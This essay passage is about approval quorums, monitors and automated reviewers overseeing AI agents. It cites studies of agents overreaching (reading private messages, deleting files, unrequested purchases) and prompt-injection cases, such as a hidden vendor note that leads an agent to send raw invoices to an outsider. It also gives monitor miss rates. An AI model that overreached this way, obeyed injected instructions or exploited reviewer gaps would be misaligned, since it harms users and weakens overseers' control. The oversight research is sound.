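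Control by design depends on project teams doing the design work, and recent evidence on whether they do is mixed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten officials are too few to represent more than 300 projects. The office that helps teams apply the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February it had filled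 three of those posts.

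## How a harmful action passes a quorum that is formally intact

An institution can collect every signature its approval rule requires even though nobody judged the action that did the damage. The argument that agents make this likely has four premises:

1. A quorum protects people from a harmful action only if its members can refuse that particular action.
2. When agents propose actions by the thousand, institutions approve them in batches or in advance.
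3. People who approve in batches or in advance don't see the particular action.
4. A quorum is complete once enough people have signed, whether or not any of them judged the action.

If all four premises are true, a log can show a full set of valid signatures on an action that every signer would have refused. But each premise needs qualification, and the conclusion applies to fewer cases than the list suggests.

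### Objections to the premises

Approvers who never see an action can still refuse the rule that would allow it, as the US surveillance court did with the certification on drug trafficking. Refusing one bad rule can prevent thousands of harmful actions, more than anyone could refuse one at a time. But approvers can only refuse a rule for a fault they can see in it, so a quorum that votes on rules does not stop harmful actions that fit a sensible rule, such as paying a forged invoice.

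A quorum may also work as a deterrent. An official planning a fraud might give up after learning that three colleagues must sign, even if none of them would have read the request. Deterrence works less well on insiders, who know how carefully their colleagues read. It does not stop an agent that overreaches by mistake, since the agent never planned to do anything wrong.

An institution can avoid approving serious actions in bulk even when its agents could propose more than its approvers can read. It could limit the number of proposals to what approvers can read, or send people only the serious ones. In 2003, Donald Rumsfeld could consider strikes one by one because only those likely to kill more than 30 civilians had to go to him. But most institutions adopt agents to get more done, so they will be reluctant to limit the volume, and sorting the proposals gives a lot of power to whoever does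 it.

Coarse approval can also show approvers patterns that they would miss when reviewing single actions. The 500 account changes that gave one official control of a network each looked harmless, but a monthly summary might have revealed the pattern. The third premise is therefore wrong about harms that arise only from a combination of actions, but it holds for a single harmful action, which approvers can easily miss on a long list and can't see at all in a standing permission.

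Finally, a rule can require judgment as well as signatures. South Korea's constitution requires the Cabinet to deliberate before the president declares martial law. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025) removed President Yoon Suk Yeol from office after he declared martial law in December 2024. In it, the Constitutional Court accepted that he had briefly explained his purpose to the prime minister and nine ministers. But he had given them no details and no chance to state their views, so the court found it hard to say that they had deliberated.

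But the court ruled four months after the meeting. A clerk can count signatures before an action is taken, but evidence of whether anyone evaluated it tends to come out later, in emails or testimony. Yoon had also failed to get the signatures of the prime minister and the relevant ministers, which anyone with access to the document could have noticed on the night of the meeting.

### Formal and real authority

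In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A superior can have formal authority but little real authority when a subordinate knows more.

In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project, and the superior can investigate the options too. Investigating takes effort for both of them. If she learns the facts, she picks the project that is best for her. If she doesn't, she won't pick one herself, because some of the options would be very bad for her. She then accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests overlap enough for his favorite project to benefit her on average, and otherwise does nothing.

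Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is

p × B + (1 − p) × q × a × B

Suppose she is so busy that her chance of learning the facts, p, is only 0.1, while his chance, q, is 0.9. Her best project is worth B = 100 to her, and his favorite project gives her on average a fraction a = 0.6 of that value. On average she gets 10 from the cases she decides herself and 48.6 from signing his proposals. If she refused everything she hadn't investigated, she would keep only the 10, so she signs. His choice goes ahead 81 percent of the time and hers 10 percent. In the remaining 9 percent, neither of them learns anything and nothing happens.

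Aghion and Tirole describe a superior with too many activities to supervise, who "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects." Approvers facing 10,000 proposed actions a day are in the same position. They have formal authority over every action, but the agent has real authority over nearly all of them.

The approver in the earlier package example knew about the −9 action and accepted it to get the other four, whereas an overloaded approver never learns that the bad action is there. Suppose 999 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are each worth +1 to her and the last is worth −500. Signing them all unread is worth 499 to her and refusing them all is worth nothing, so signing is the better of those two policies, even though it lets the −500 action through.

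The theory assumes that the subordinate's favorite project always has some value to the superior, so it describes mediocre choices better than disasters. It also treats overload as partly useful, because a subordinate works harder on proposals when he expects to get his way. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organization always gives its superiors somewhat too much to supervise. This benefit is probably smaller with AI agents, since the chance of being overruled by a manager would not obviously make software search less for good solutions.

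#### Can later review make up for it?

Auditors can read the log afterward, reverse harmful actions that approval missed and tighten the rule, but they may leave some of those actions in place because reversing them would do more harm. Aghion and Tirole consider a similar arrangement, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can stop the project later at some loss to herself. She stops it only if letting it continue would harm her more. If undoing an action would mean a loss of 10 units, an action that does 8 units of harm will stand even after she finds it.

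Later review therefore works well for actions that are easy to undo, such as wrongly locking someone's account. It only partly helped the foreign students, who got their records back but not their visas, and it could not help the children in Minab.

Reviewers face the same volume as approvers. People at Anthropic can carefully judge the few dozen cases that reach them each week, but software largely determines which cases those are.

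### A model of attention

A small model with invented numbers shows how quickly a growing number of proposed actions can weaken a quorum. Three approvers must all approve an action for it to pass, and their mistakes are independent. Each approver has 60 minutes a day and divides them equally among the proposed actions. An approver who studies a harmful action for t minutes has an e^(−t/2) chance of missing the harm. With no study, the approver is certain to miss it, and each additional two minutes cuts the chance of a miss by almost two-thirds.

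| Actions per day | Time for each | One approver misses the harm | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 22% | 1.1% |
| 60 | 1 minute | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 86% | 64% |
| 600 | 6 seconds | 95% | 86% |

The institution's rule and three approvers are the same in every row, and its log is always complete. A harmful action gets through about once in 90 attempts when there are 20 actions a day, and usually gets through when there are 600.

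Adding a signature barely helps at high volume. With 600 actions a day, a fourth approver would lower the chance that everyone misses the harm from 86 to 82 percent. That chance depends on the total time approvers spend on an action, which is nine minutes in the first row. Spending nine minutes on each of the 600 actions would take 90 approvers.

Those 90 people would each have only six seconds per action. In the model, their quick looks catch as much as three careful readings, which is too generous. If an approver needs the first 30 seconds to work out what an action is, a shorter review catches nothing, and every harmful action passes at both 200 and 600 actions a day. At 20 a day, the chance that all three approvers miss a harmful action rises only from 1.1 to 2.4 percent.

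In another way, the model overstates the risk, because sensible approvers don't divide their time equally. Suppose a quick sort picks out 20 of the 600 actions, all three approvers spend three minutes on each of them, and the harmful action is among those 20 half the time. The harmful action then gets through in 51 percent of cases instead of 86. Even a mediocre sort is worth having, unless the agent does the sorting or someone learns how to avoid being picked out. The curve is made up, however, and only experiments can establish how often real approvers miss harmful actions.

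### When approvers share a blind spot

The 1.1 percent figure also assumes that the three approvers make mistakes independently. If they all read the same one-paragraph summary, wording that misleads one of them will probably mislead the others. If they always catch or miss the harm together, a harmful action passes 22 percent of the time, as it would with a single approver. If they act as one in half of all cases and independently in the rest, it passes about 12 percent of the time.

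The result is even worse if the summary leaves out the harmful fact, because neither more reading time nor more readers will help. US databases listed the school in Minab as a Revolutionary Guard site, so ten officers relying on that entry would all have seen a military target.

The people who write summaries may have reasons to leave things out. Aghion and Tirole predict that a subordinate whose interests differ sharply from his superior's will tell her less if she can overrule him, because she is more likely to do so when she is well informed. An official who wants an order approved and also writes the description the approvers read is in this position.

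An institution can make approvers' mistakes more independent by giving each approver a different source. One could read the agent's summary, another the actual commands, and a third could phone the office the action affects. Approvers with different interests may also help. According to Aghion and Tirole, superiors who disagree have more reason to find out the facts for themselves instead of relying on one another's recommendations. But a clever subordinate may be able to play them off against each other.

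Approvers can also weaken a quorum by relying on one another to do the checking. Aghion and Tirole consider partners who share a project's profits equally. With five partners, each gets a fifth of the benefit of checking, and a check matters only if none of the others has already found the problem. Adding partners can therefore reduce the total amount of checking, though it can also increase it if checking quickly becomes exhausting for one person.

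In the attention model, two approvers who spend three minutes each both miss a harmful action 5 percent of the time. If the institution replaces them with five approvers who each spend only one minute because four others are checking, all five miss it 8 percent of the time.

### Two of two against any two of five

A larger group of approvers can protect less even if each of them works just as hard. In the earlier example of 20 actions a day, an approver spends three minutes on each action and misses a harmful one 22 percent of the time. Under a two-of-two rule, a harmful action passes only if both approvers miss it, which happens 5 percent of the time.

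Now suppose that five approvers all study the action, any two signatures are enough, and a refusal doesn't block it. There is a 28 percent chance that all five spot the harm and a 41 percent chance that exactly one misses it. In the remaining 31 percent of cases, at least two miss it, and their signatures are enough. The action is six times as likely to pass as before, even though more people have looked at it. With ten approvers and the same two-signature requirement, it would pass 69 percent of the time.

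When an action needs two approvals, a requester can get them from the two least careful people in the group. If one approver refuses, the requester can ask another. Each person added to the group is another chance to find a careless approver.

A stricter rule also stops more good actions. The last column below assumes that each approver wrongly refuses 5 percent of good actions.

| Rule | Harmful action passes | Good action stopped |
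|---|---|---|
| Two of two | 5% | 10% |
| Any two of five | 31% | Almost never |
| Any three of five | 8% | 0.1% |
| Any four of five | 1% | 2% |
| All five, so one refusal blocks | 0.06% | 23% |

The same five people spend the same three minutes per action under each of the last four rules, but the rules differ in how many refusals it takes to block an action. If one refusal is enough, almost nothing harmful passes, but almost a quarter of the good actions fail too, and one stubborn or bribed approver can stop the work. The four-of-five rule passes fewer harmful actions and blocks fewer good ones than two-of-two, although it uses two and a half times as much of the approvers' time.

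Institutions choose two-of-five rules because people go on vacation and emergencies happen at night. They can keep this flexibility without ignoring refusals. For example, a single refusal could raise the number of required signatures from two to four, and the approver who refused could tell the others why. A requester would then gain little by taking a refused request to other approvers.

### South Korea, December 2024

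Human institutions have often had a protection besides formal approval, because the people who carry out an order can refuse it. On December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Their helicopters needed clearance to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for.

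His refusals delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, while lawmakers hurried to the building. At about 1 a.m., 190 of them voted unanimously to lift martial law, which ended by dawn, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025).

Others refused too. A legal officer in the Army's 1st Corps told her superiors that their order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops, though Won notes that other corps did. The military refused the defense minister's order to remove lawmakers from the building and detain them, according to OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024). The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties by the military and police."

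The refusals were far from complete. Soldiers broke windows to get into the Assembly's main building. All seven members of one command's legal office objected to seizing the election commission's servers, but troops still went to the commission, took staff members' phones and filmed its computer systems. In December 2025 the Constitutional Court removed the national police chief for sending hundreds of officers to the Assembly and trying to block lawmakers, according to Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* (2025). Won reports that the chief did not cooperate with Yoon's order to arrest the lawmakers.

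The best-known refusal is now the subject of a criminal case. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge toward the Assembly, and the defense ministry decorated him for it in September 2025. But *Special prosecutor indicts ex-Capital Defense Command brigade chief* (Yu, 2026) reports evidence that he had earlier told them to go in with batons and remove the people inside.

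At about 1:04 a.m., Cho was still describing the mission as removing everyone from the Assembly, and about 20 minutes later he told the unit to wait nearby, according to investigators' findings in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026). A special prosecutor charged him in August 2026 with playing an important role in an insurrection, arguing that he changed course only after the Assembly had voted. An earlier special prosecutor had cleared him, and an official from that team, quoted in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), said that prosecuting soldiers for failing to refuse an unlawful order meant judging them in hindsight.

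Whatever a court decides about his motives, Cho could change his mind because the order was still his to carry out as the situation developed. An approver who had signed a standing order weeks earlier would not have had that chance.

To refuse a harmful order, people also have to understand what it is for. Prosecutors said Yoon ordered drones into North Korea around October 2024 to provoke its military and create a pretext for martial law. The flights went ahead, and to the people launching the drones they may have looked like an ordinary secret mission. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). In February, he had received a life sentence for the insurrection.

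### When agents carry out the orders

The more people an order depends on, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an illegal order needs the cooperation of ten people, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 11 percent. If obedient agents replace those ten people and three human approvers must agree, each with the same chance of refusing, the order passes 51 percent of the time. If the approvers have already signed a standing permission that covers the order, it passes every time.

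Real people influence one another, so their refusals aren't independent. One colonel's refusal may encourage others, but soldiers who believe a coup has already succeeded may all go along with it. Amnesty International attributes the South Korean refusals to judgments shaped by decades of holding people accountable for past abuses, and adding a line to an approval form can't produce such judgments.

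If agents replace everyone who could have refused an order, including pilots, clerks, legal officers and colonels, the quorum's members may be the only people who can still say no. To do that, they would need what Colonel Kim had: a specific request and the power to delay it until he got an answer.

#### Could the agents refuse?

The main counterargument is that agents could refuse some actions themselves. One proposal, law-following AI, would train government systems to follow the law instead of only their instructions. Such an agent would address the weakness in coarse approval because it is involved in every action it carries out, and its attention to each one doesn't shrink to six seconds when there are 600 a day. Even if a human approver signed a broad permission, the agent would decline to carry out an illegal order under it.

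Forethought supports more work on the idea but lists open questions, including which laws agents should have to follow and how they should decide whether an action would probably break one. The law is often unclear in the cases that matter most. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Tom Davidson about AI-enabled coups on a podcast, jokes that he is only 90 percent sure the US Air Force is constitutional, since the Constitution mentions only an army and a navy.

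Yoon claimed that a national crisis justified martial law, and the Constitutional Court took months to reject the claim formally. An agent asked to clear the helicopters at 10:46 p.m. would have had to answer within minutes. Colonel Kim only had to insist on knowing the flight's purpose, which he could do without settling the constitutional question. Training an agent to withhold help until someone states a specific, lawful purpose may be easier than training it to judge constitutional questions well, although a determined official could lie about the purpose.

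Courts can also be compromised. Davidson suggests that agents could act on their best prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, he points out, agents would help with a coup if the judges had joined it. But the condition gives agents a lot of discretion, since they would have to decide when judges have stopped acting in good faith.

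Filan's deeper worry is that agents could enforce the law too well. The American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and an automated army that always upheld the law might have made that impossible. Davidson agrees that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much. He adds that nobody can stay neutral, because a government that automates its military also decides, at least implicitly, whom that military will support in a constitutional crisis.

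Agents also lack the variety that made human refusal useful. Each soldier judges an order by their own conscience, but copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake. Davidson suggests using two AI systems trained separately by different companies, one to control a military robot and the other able to shut it down. If each failed to recognize an illegal order 22 percent of the time, both would fail about 5 percent of the time, provided their mistakes were independent. The mistakes may not be fully independent if the companies use similar data and training methods.

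Using law-following agents also leaves open the question of who can change them. A leader who wants obedient agents could order new training or instructions that stop them from refusing. But an institution changes its agents' basic rules far less often than the agents act. Five approvers can't read 10,000 actions a day, but they can spend a morning on one proposal to change what the agents will refuse to do, as long as nobody has hidden it in a list of 600 routine updates.

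## Does approving each action work better? Evidence from AI agents

In several 2026 experiments with AI agents, people often approved harmful actions even when they had to decide on each one separately. Most objections to coarse approval assume that people would stop harmful actions in that situation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both consider approval fatigue a core weakness of asking about every action. Users get so used to confirming requests that they stop checking them.

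### The Android precedent

Phone makers faced the same problem a decade earlier. Until 2015, anyone installing an Android app saw a list of what it could access, such as contacts or location, and had to accept the whole list or not install it. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed 25 in a laboratory for *Android Permissions* (2012). In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list while installing an app. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

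Primal Wijesekera and colleagues then studied how apps used these permissions. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), they recorded app activity on 36 people's phones and interviewed the owners. At least 80 percent would have liked to block at least one request for protected data, and overall the owners wanted to block more than a third of requests. They had no chance to do so because they had approved the permissions all at once, when they installed each app.

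Asking about every request wasn't realistic either, since the 36 phones had logged 27 million data points. From 2015, Android instead asked users the first time an app tried to use something sensitive, such as the camera. That is still a standing permission, but a narrower one, and users can usually see what the app is doing when they decide. Salerno and colleagues conclude from this and similar research that showing people a prompt doesn't ensure they understand it.

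### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic ran a much larger test before it made auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the text had changed.

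Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. Testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5 percent of those it missed. The hard cases were partly the same for both, and this kind of overlap weakens a quorum.

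Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Growing inattention may explain the drop, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

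If an action needed unanimous approval and each approver independently caught 13.6 percent of harmful actions, three approvers would all miss a harmful action 65 percent of the time, and five would all miss it 48 percent of the time. Matching the automated reviewer's catch rate would take about 15 approvers, or 43 if each caught 5 percent, the late-session rate.

These numbers probably don't carry over directly to an institution. Anthropic was testing its own product. None of the testers' own projects were at risk, so they had little reason to read carefully, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful than usual. Software designed to block destructive commands is also well suited to catching a clearly dangerous one. The test is weaker evidence for cases where the danger depends on what the user wanted.

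Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

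### Single prompts and whole plans

According to Anthropic, users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. This may be because people judge a whole plan more carefully than a single action, which would count against requiring approval for each action.

The gap in refusal rates between plans and commands is smaller than it looks, because one plan can cover many commands. Suppose a plan covers 16 commands and a user would refuse each one 3 percent of the time, independently. The chance of refusing at least one is then 39 percent, the same as for the plan. With the plan, though, the user makes one decision instead of 16, and makes it before the agent has done any work.

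People may also refuse plans and single commands for different reasons. A user might reject a plan to redesign a login page because they prefer another layout, which shows attention but has little to do with danger. Most single commands are routine, so approving nearly all of them could be correct. Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous single command, but not whether they would notice a dangerous step inside a plan.

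Android's installation screens also grouped many permissions into one approval, and most people ignored them. A coding plan describes work that the user asked for, in words the user understands, while the screens listed technical permissions for an app that hadn't done anything yet. Whether people already have a view on what they're approving may matter more than how much they approve at once.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

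Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared individual approval with standing rules directly. In the study, 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day of email, an airport trip and travel paperwork. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

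Participants used one of three systems. Some approved or denied every action. Others had a model that allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model refers some | Own rules |
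|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing rules |
| Approved when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The 39.6 percent is the raw rate, 97 of 245 actions. After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. The gap between rules and model referral was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

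Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have stopped every overreach action without blocking anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask."

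Why these participants approved more is unclear. Those who wrote "never" rules dropped out of the later decisions, which left a more permissive group answering the requests. But that can't explain the lower share blocked overall, which includes automatic blocks. Perhaps a request seemed more legitimate when the participant's own rule had prompted it. Of 56 overreach actions of a kind that participants had said before the task they would never allow, they approved 24 when an "ask" rule brought the decision back to them.

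Some of the overreach was also harmless. Nearly everyone in all three groups approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that call, the approval rates would be 32 percent for people who decided on each action, 40 percent with model referral and 61 percent with rules, so the pattern holds.

The sample was small, and not everyone was randomly assigned. Yan first assigned people to the three systems at random, then recruited 19 more for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. With only the 16 randomly assigned members of the rules group counted, the gap with individual approval was slightly larger, at 25 points. No participant had real money or messages at stake.

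People who approved each action blocked most of the overreach, even though they spent about eight seconds on each request. That is roughly the time five overloaded officials would have per action in the illustration with 10,000 actions. It may be enough to judge a plainly worded request about a familiar subject, but it would not be enough to judge an unfamiliar script.

Sending reviewers fewer requests didn't help in this experiment. The model-referral group spent 12 seconds on each request, 50% longer, but blocked slightly less. This is weak evidence against the argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) that reviewers have limited attention and answer five questions more carefully than 300. It is weak because 18 requests were probably too few to exhaust anyone. Turan also found only moderate agreement among reviewers about which of 125 agent actions were risky (0.52 on a scale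 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so even attentive approvers will disagree.

### What the prompt shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, kept individual approval and changed the information on the screen. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw invoices.

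In the experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. With a conventional short prompt, they approved 55 percent of the harmful requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut this to 43 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps cut it to 33 percent. A fourth screen contained the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect in a sentence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. With that screen, volunteers approved 24 percent of the harmful requests.

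Most of the improvement came from simply providing the facts. The further gain from the summary sentence was too uncertain to rule out chance, and Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis. Decisions also took longer on the better screens, typically 33 seconds on the fourth compared with 16 on the first. Approval of harmless requests fell from 92 to 86 percent. When harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, the summary did no better than the log.

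Reports from actual use show the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, with some overlap, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

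### Why the results differ

People decided on actions one at a time in both Anthropic's study and Yan's, but the experiments differed in almost every other way. People caught 13.6 percent of the harmful commands in Anthropic's study and more than half of the overreach in Yan's.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Whether a person or a model decided | When and how people decided | What the screen showed |
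| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Share that people stopped, deciding one at a time | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45% to 76% |

One likely reason for the gap is how rare the bad requests were. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner found that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 percent of them when half of the images contained a tool and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Harmful proposals from a well-behaved agent should also be rare, so Anthropic's low figure may be closer to ordinary conditions than the other two. Hossain and colleagues also warn that their own even split of good and bad requests may not reflect ordinary conditions.

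Anthropic's result doesn't support coarse approval, because the automated reviewer that replaced the human judge still assessed each command separately. It shows that checking single actions can work well when the checker doesn't tire. Of the three experiments, only Yan's compared individual decisions with standing rules, and the individual decisions blocked more.

The two studies also used their models differently. Anthropic's model blocks actions, while Yan's could only allow an action or refer it to a person. Yan's model referred ten actions, including all seven that were overreach, and people then approved almost half of those seven. If it had blocked all ten, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven actions the tasks required. The model made these decisions only once, before the study began, so this was a single good result on a short list of actions.

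None of the studies tested a quorum, and none involved officials or a decision with serious consequences. Officials sign their names and may have to explain themselves to a court, which could make them more careful than a tester with nothing at stake. But the Cigna doctors signed their names too, without reading the files. An experiment could at least test a quorum by giving the same requests, few of them harmful, to single approvers and to groups of three.

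### What people say and what they click

Software practitioners describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In the October 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because the answers were self-reported.

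Three-quarters of them said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56 percent would never give an agent full administrative control. If that is true in practice, a 97 percent approval rate could still include careful review of a few serious requests. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a serious request when they faced one. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues reported having "stopped caring" after seeing enough similar requests.

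Some systems learn what to allow from a person's past decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in situations such as booking travel or filing taxes. Their model predicted the answers with 85.1 percent accuracy, or 94.4 percent when it answered only the cases it was most confident about. Without any record of the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent.

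Accuracy here means agreement with what people chose, and their choices included mistakes. Almost all participants (97 percent) shared more than a task required at least once. When participants wrongly believed some data was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. A model that perfectly predicted Anthropic's testers would have approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

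### Whose consent does an automated reviewer carry?

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. For nearly everything else, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reconsiders only what the first flagged. The slower check treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized unless the user's messages cover it.

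Auto mode has the parts of a standing pre-authorization, with some unusual features.

| Part | In auto mode |
|---|---|
| Scope | Almost anything the agent may try during a session |
| Conditions | Anthropic's instructions and more than twenty blocking rules, some of which users can edit |
| Judge | A second model, also from Anthropic |
| Limit on use | None on approvals, but three blocks in a row or twenty in a session bring back manual approval |
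| End date | None |
| Revocation | The user can switch modes at any time |

The argument that auto mode's approvals carry the user's consent is that people often delegate decisions. A company owner who hires a purchasing manager has authorized the manager's purchases, including those the owner never hears about. Auto mode is more specific than most standing rules, because it evaluates each action once the details are known and compares it with what the user asked for. A rule that allows every Python command does neither. A user who turns on auto mode after reading how it works has arguably consented to more than a tired user who clicks "approve" for the 60th time.

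However, predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement. A neighbor who would happily lend you her car still hasn't agreed to until you ask. Many users also never chose auto mode, which is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). And what it permits can change without a new decision by the user. After the safety company Apollo Research found attacks that got through, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, and the reviewer's miss rate on those and similar attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. This was an improvement, but most users would not have known that what was allowed had changed.

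The reviewer's mistakes strengthen the second argument. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR," meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat that as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic calls this mistaking "approval-shaped evidence" for consent, and says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

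Automated approval is therefore better described as a standing pre-authorization whose conditions a model interprets. Someone consented to the system, and how much that consent means depends on whether they chose the system and knew roughly what it would allow. The model then decides whether to approve each action. In an institution, an automated approval therefore shouldn't count as a signature. If three officials all let the same automated reviewer answer for them, the log would show a complete quorum even though only the reviewer had judged the action.

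Refusing an action raises fewer difficulties than approving one, because a refusal doesn't commit anyone to it. An institution doesn't have to decide whether software can consent before adding an automated reviewer that can only block actions, as long as people still give any required approvals.

#### The actions it misses

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every step. But in an August 2026 blog post, he points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and calls for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries most about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running tests, and the program that fetches them secretly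 sends the user's data elsewhere. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic commissioned outside tests of this risk. Trajectory Labs tried 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against the same models without auto mode, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. The attackers had also optimized their attacks against an older Claude model.

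The miss rate depends heavily on the kind of action. Auto mode missed about nine (17 percent) of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be 9 to 30 percent. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation, using 128 requests that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Yan reports that automated permission systems missed some of the actions that went too far. Unclear instructions are common at work, and they leave the reviewer with the least evidence of what the user agreed to.

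Whether a miss rate of 11 or 17 percent is acceptable depends on the number of attempts and the harm each could do. If agents attempted ten dangerous actions in a year and the reviewer had an 11 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 69 percent. That may be tolerable if the actions only delete files that someone can restore from a backup. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

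## How to decide which actions need their own approval

An institution that can't review every action carefully has to choose which ones to review. Cost is a sensible place to start. A separate review of an action pays for itself when

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is how much the review raises the chance of catching the harm, and c is the cost of the review.

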